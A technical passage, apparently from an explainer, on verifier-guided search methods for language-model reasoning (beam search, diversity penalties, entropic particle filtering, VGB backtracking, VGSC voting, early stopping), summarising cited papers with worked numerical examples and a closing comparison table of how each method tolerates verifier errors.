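├─ 10 lamps at full price   0.81   keep   → $25 profit
├─ 20 lamps at full price   0.74   keep   → $150 profit
├─ 30 lamps at full price   0.70   drop   → $275 profit (correct)
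└─ 40 lamps at full price   0.35   drop   → $400 profit
```

The correct version scores 0.04 too low to stay in the beam, and later scores can't restore it because every later candidate starts from 10 or 20 lamps. A threshold loop might stop when the later steps score badly. Beam search only ranks prefixes, so it continues with the highest-scoring ones, even if none scores above 0.1.

Generating more candidates can make this better or worse. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow bell curves of equal width, with the average for correct ones two standard deviations higher. The chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct then depends on what the extra candidates are:

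| Candidates | Exactly one is correct | Each has a 25% chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 60% |
| 16 | 59% | 90% |
| 64 | 38% | 98% |

In the middle column, every extra candidate is wrong and could get a high score by chance. In the right-hand column, some of the extra candidates are correct, and the same verifier does better with a larger pool.

A wider beam also helps. When one of 16 candidates is correct, keeping the top four instead of the top one raises the chance of retaining the correct one from 59% to 89%. But a correct candidate can be dropped at every step, so after ten such steps in a row, a beam of four would hold a correct path only 30% of the time.

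### Evidence against wider search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates whole solutions independently. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators and two verifiers, a value model and a process reward model. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

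With one finished solution per problem, beam search was ahead on both GSM8K and MATH. With 32, it was behind on both. These are its leads over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for the generator DeepSeekMath:

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
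| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training only on levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favored beam search, which generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it finished. At equal compute, beam search would have a smaller early lead and a larger deficit later.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that beam search with the value model failed to solve. They counted a prefix as valid if at least one of its sampled continuations (4 for GSM8K, 16 for MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the generator had written a valid prefix, but the value model had ranked it too low to keep. The true share could be lower, because some of those prefixes may have contained errors that a continuation happened to correct.

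Choosing prefixes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to survive, raised by up to 11.8 points the share of selection steps at which a valid prefix survived. The gain was largest on the MATH levels left out of training, where the verifier was least reliable. The tests covered only single selection steps, so the effect on a complete search is uncertain.

### Evidence for wider search with a better score

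Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two kinds of score. The first was perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model that generated it, where lower is better. The second came from a process reward model trained on mathematics. The test set, MR-BEN, has 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. With a beam width of k, the search generated k² candidates at each step, so there were 16 to choose from at the largest width, four.

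| Generator | Change from width 1 to 4, perplexity | Change from width 1 to 4, process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The losses with perplexity are less certain than the difference between the two scores, because the standard errors reached 3.4 points at width four. But individual searches show how a poor scoring method can mislead a search. On biology questions with Mistral, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections. In one of these close selections, the search dropped a correct path that trailed a wrong one by 0.009. Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that a single attempt got right and the width-four search got wrong. The wrong paths consistently had better perplexity, so the search found better-scoring paths but not correct answers.

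### What reconciles the two results

The two experiments measure different things. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any finished solution is correct, which suits a system with a proof checker or thorough tests at the end. Dalal and colleagues scored the single answer the search returned. If a system can't pick out the correct solution among 32, repeated sampling's higher coverage is of little use. The ranges tested also barely overlap. Dalal and colleagues kept at most four prefixes, while repeated sampling overtook the search guided by the process reward model on GSM8K only at about 16.

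*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains why the harm is greatest on hard problems. The paper calls a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer. A beam of width w loses every viable prefix only if at least w wrong ones outrank them all. If each candidate is viable with probability p, then N candidates include at least one viable prefix with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising N increases that chance, but it also adds wrong candidates that might score extremely well. On easy problems p is high, and the greater chance of a viable prefix tends to outweigh the added wrong candidates, as in the right-hand column of the candidate table. On hard problems p is lower, and the search is closer to the middle column.

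Dalal and colleagues turn the second effect into a formula. Let Δ be the average lead of a correct candidate's score over a wrong one's, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each score. They estimate the largest useful pool as

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

With Δ = 2σ, n is about 8. This is a conservative estimate because the formula assumes exactly one correct candidate at any pool size. Even with one correct candidate among 16 and Δ = 2σ, the top-scoring candidate is right 59% of the time, far more often than a random pick. Dalal and colleagues accept that search may keep helping beyond n. For a width of four, the formula requires Δ ≥ 2.33σ, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95. The best process reward model in the EngTrace audit reached only 0.825, so the gains at width four probably show that the formula is too strict, not that the verifier was accurate enough to satisfy it.

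Random noise that affects the scores of correct and wrong candidates equally gives a concave ROC curve, so it also can't explain accuracy falling below that of a single attempt. A real fall therefore suggests a worse problem, such as a verifier that systematically scores one kind of wrong text too highly, or scores that are more spread out for wrong candidates than for correct ones.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove conditions under which beam search should outperform sampling complete answers. Their search ranks prefixes by the generator's own probabilities, estimated from samples, and uses a reward model only on finished answers. If the generator picks the right token 80% of the time at each of 50 positions, a complete attempt is right about once in 70,000 tries, while the number of samples their search needs grows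 only polynomially with length. To get this guarantee, they first discard candidates that rarely appear in the samples. Without that filter, if the right token has a 1% chance, a search with up to 625 samples per prefix will in some cases lose the right answer at least half the time.

The guarantee requires the correct prefix to be more probable than every wrong prefix of the same length, by a fixed margin per token. He et al. show that without this condition, a beam of width one can discard the correct path at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it takes. Even when the correct path is kept, errors in the final reward model can still lead to a wrong choice. The perplexity results suggest real questions often don't meet the condition. Early pruning therefore helps when the score agrees with correctness at every step, and extra compute can't correct for disagreement between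 the two.

Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing beam widths one and two on labelled problems before widening a beam. If width two brings no gain, a better verifier is likely to help more than a wider beam.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

A wider beam offers little protection if its prefixes all contain the same mistake. Four paraphrases of "10 lamps at full price" could fill a beam of four, and a verifier that overrates one of them will probably overrate the rest. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the set of prefixes that maximises

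total score − B × √(total similarity),

where the similarity runs from 0 to 1 for each ordered pair, including each prefix paired with itself. B sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two paraphrases score 0.81 and 0.80 and have a similarity of 0.95. A different prefix scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.2 to the first paraphrase. With B = 0.5, the pair of paraphrases has a value of 1.61 − 0.5 × √3.9 = 0.62. The first paraphrase and the different prefix have a combined value of 1.51 − 0.5 × √2.4 = 0.74, so the system keeps that pair.

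On MATH500, with a budget of 64 trajectories, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini from 66.4% with ordinary beam search to 70.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 76.6% to 78.8%. Best-of-64 reached 65.8% and 76.8%, respectively. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17% to 35%, but these are relative gains, inflated by the AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. For example, going from 8.9% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 counts as an 88% improvement.

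The method adds about 0.3% to the running time. It helps when the verifier overrates a cluster of similar prefixes, but not when it overrates several quite different mistakes or scores the correct path so low that diversity doesn't keep it in the search.

### Delaying the choice with entropic particle filtering

Early scores are often overconfident. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, compared a process reward model's scores for partial solutions with how often those solutions ended correctly. The scores were consistently too high. Their remedy modifies particle filtering, a method that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called particles:

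1. The generator adds a step to each particle.
2. The verifier scores the results, and the system turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The system draws a new set of particles according to the weights. High-weight ones may appear several times, and low-weight ones may vanish.

If one particle has nearly all the weight, its copies soon replace the rest. The effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures how evenly the weight is spread. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9.

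Entropic particle filtering flattens the weights when the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles. It divides the scores by a temperature of

(number of particles / effective sample size) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the maximum. A fifth of the way through, the temperature in the example is 2.08 × 0.8 = 1.66, and the weights become about 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. With the drawing method that Giannone and colleagues use, each weaker particle's chance of surviving the round rises from 40% to 64%. They apply the rule only in the first half of the permitted steps. After that, the search favours high scores as usual.

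An optional look-ahead generates one more step from each particle, scores it, multiplies the particle's weight by that score, and then discards the step. This adds one generated step and one verifier call per particle in each round that uses it. Giannone and colleagues found that look-ahead could match the version without it on AIME 2024 with a quarter to half as many particles.

Delaying the choice worked best when the model could write longer solutions. On AIME 2025, with a limit of 12,000 tokens per answer, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.9% with entropic particle filtering and 26.6% with ordinary particle filtering. With a limit of 4,000, the scores were 18.9% and 20.0%, respectively. The test has 30 problems, so the 12.3-point gap at the higher limit amounts to fewer than four problems. Flattening the weights itself uses almost no compute, but the solutions tend to be longer.

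The method tolerates early scores that are too extreme, provided later scores correct them. It doesn't help when the verifier keeps accepting a wrong step. If "10 lamps at full price" and the steps that follow from it keep scoring highly, the wrong path still ranks highest when the search starts to narrow. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compensate for a consistently inaccurate signal.

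### Moving backwards with VGB

The methods so far try not to lose the correct path. VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can return to it by deleting steps. It treats all possible partial answers as a tree and moves through it at random, one step at a time. At a prefix with score V, it stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it chooses between these moves in proportion to their weights:

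- back to the previous prefix, with weight V
- forward to a particular next step, with weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the score of the resulting prefix.

Suppose VGB has reached "10 lamps at full price", which scores 0.8. The only consistent next step puts 30 lamps on sale at half price, and the verifier, comparing this with the problem, scores the result 0.1. The backward weight is 0.8 and the forward weight is 0.1, so when VGB moves, it goes back 89% of the time. It may choose the wrong version of step 2 again, but it will probably go back again because the step that follows scores so low.

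With ideal scores, the forward weights add up to V, the current score, and half of all moves go backwards. VGB moves backwards more than half the time when the next steps look worse than the current score implied.

Errors in the intermediate scores cancel out in the long run. An inflated score for a prefix makes VGB more likely to move to it from a shorter one, but also more likely to backtrack from it. Each answer's long-run share among complete answers therefore depends only on the generator's probability for it and the final check. The errors cancel even when the scores are slightly biased towards one action, as in the case that distorted the forward-only method's output.

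The main guarantee assumes an exact check of complete answers and intermediate scores within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal ones. For answers of H steps, VGB then needs roughly

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

moves, apart from logarithmic factors, to get as close as desired to the ideal distribution. At that point it is at a complete answer with probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so it may have to run about H times. That makes the total proportional to H³, or H² with a modified version. Even H² is expensive, since ten steps mean on the order of a hundred moves, compared with 12 attempts in the simple ten-step loop.

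Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for when the scores are accurate only on average and there is no exact final check. VGB still gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, but the bound on the number of moves grows with the fifth power of H.

The experiments with VGB mostly tested whether it produces the right mix of correct answers. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, with exact checks at the end. The error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with the forward-only method, while the share of distinct test cases was about the same (37.4% and 37.0%). When the task was to write sentences without the letter "e", VGB produced more coherent ones, according to a language-model judge. VGB also found correct answers in less time on an artificial task with delayed feedback, but it used more compute in most of the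 other tests. The experiments stopped at the first complete answer instead of running for the number of moves in the theorem, and none of them involved long mathematical reasoning.

VGB tolerates moderate errors at any step, including ones that repeat on every visit. It cannot recover from a score of zero for a correct prefix, because it then never enters that prefix. A severe false acceptance can delay it for a very long time. If the ideal score is 0.01 and the verifier gives 0.8, (1 + ε)⁴ is about 41 million, and the bound is too loose to be useful. An exact final check prevents VGB from finishing with a wrong answer, but without one, it can output a mistake that scores highly all the way to the end.

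Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, describe a simpler way to go back:

1. The generator writes a token, and the verifier checks the prefix.
2. If the verifier rejects it, the system deletes the last B tokens and replaces them with the generator's most probable choices.
3. After Q deletions, the system continues without deleting anything more.

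Backtracking B tokens up to Q times adds at most Q × B generated tokens. Botta and colleagues found that it improved accuracy, diversity and compute efficiency when CodeLlama wrote Python test cases. It can't repair a mistake that the verifier detects more than B tokens later or never detects. It can also repeat a mistake if that mistake is the generator's most probable choice.

### Voting over guided trajectories

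Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use scores to guide each solution and then let the solutions vote. The method, VGSC, needs two scores between 0 and 1. V estimates whether the latest step is correct, and Q estimates whether the prefix will lead to the right answer. Q matters because a step can be correct without making progress, like the repeated sentence that Patil and colleagues' verifier kept approving. VGSC works as follows:

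1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. The system accepts it with probability w = (V × Q)^α, where α controls how much the scores matter.
3. If the system rejects it, the generator proposes another, up to five in all.
4. If the system rejects all five, it picks one at random, with chances proportional to w/(1 − w).
5. After building several complete solutions independently in this way, the system returns their most common answer.

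A step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.6 has a 54% chance of acceptance when α = 1 and a 5% chance when α = 5.

If a proposal's average chance of acceptance is Z, all C proposals fail with probability (1 − Z)^C. Otherwise, the accepted steps follow exactly the distribution that the two scores imply. The system used the fallback in line 4 for about 46% of steps at α = 1 and up to 71% at α = 20, although Fadeeva and colleagues call it relatively infrequent. The system therefore often keeps a step it has just rejected. Choosing by w/(1 − w) limits the resulting bias but doesn't remove it.

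Fadeeva and colleagues tested their method with three generators of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. They report that it had higher average accuracy than plain voting, voting weighted by verifier scores, and beam search. They trained the model that produces Q on ten sampled continuations per training prefix. The method can generate up to five proposals per step and compute two scores for each, although accepting a proposal early reduces the number needed.

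Voting corrects verifier errors that differ between solutions, since these rarely lead to the same wrong answer, but a persistent false acceptance affects every solution in the same way. Suppose the generator reads a problem correctly 50% of the time, makes one particular misreading 30% of the time, and makes other mistakes the rest of the time. Plain voting would usually return the right answer. If the system accepts the correct reading with probability 0.5, the misreading with 0.8 and the other mistakes with 0.2, the shares among accepted steps become 47%, 45% and 8%. The vote is then nearly as likely to favor the misreading as the correct reading.

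### Stopping when the scores peak

A search can also end early, once the quality of its steps seems to have peaked. One way to detect this is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the latest score lies above the average of the earlier ones. If earlier steps averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a step that scores 0.85 has a z-score of 2.5. A rule with a z-score threshold of 2 would end the search there and finish the solution from that prefix.

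Ending the search when the verifier's scores peak saves compute. The rule also tolerates a verifier whose scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, because it compares scores only with others from the same verifier. But a single false acceptance looks just like a peak, so the rule can end the search on a wrong path just when more exploration would help most. It is therefore safest with an independent check of the final answer.

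### Choosing a method

A builder can choose among these methods by collecting wrong prefixes that the verifier scored highly, letting the generator continue them, and recording how the scores change. If the scores usually fall within a step or two, moving backwards is promising. If they fall gradually, delaying the choice may be enough. If they stay high to the end, no method in this table will reliably recover from the error, and the system needs a different verifier or an exact check of the final answer.

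| Method | Extra compute | Verifier errors it tolerates | Verifier errors that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Several continuations and scores for each prefix at every step | A few overrated prefixes, if the beam has room for a correct one too | One low score for the only correct path |
| Beam search with a similarity penalty | About 0.3% more time than beam search | Many overrated copies of one mistake | Several different overrated mistakes |
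| Entropic particle filtering | Little beyond particle filtering; look-ahead adds a step per particle | Overconfident early scores that later ones correct | False acceptances that persist |
| VGB | Moves grow at least with the square of the length | Moderate errors at any step, even repeated ones | Zero for a correct prefix; persistent false acceptances without an exact final check |
| Deleting the last few tokens | At most Q × B generated tokens | False acceptances that the verifier soon notices | Errors it notices late or never |
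| VGSC | Several solutions, with up to five proposals per step | Errors that differ between solutions | A mistake it favours in every solution |
| Stopping at a peak | Less than a full search | Scores that are all too high or too low | A single overrated step |
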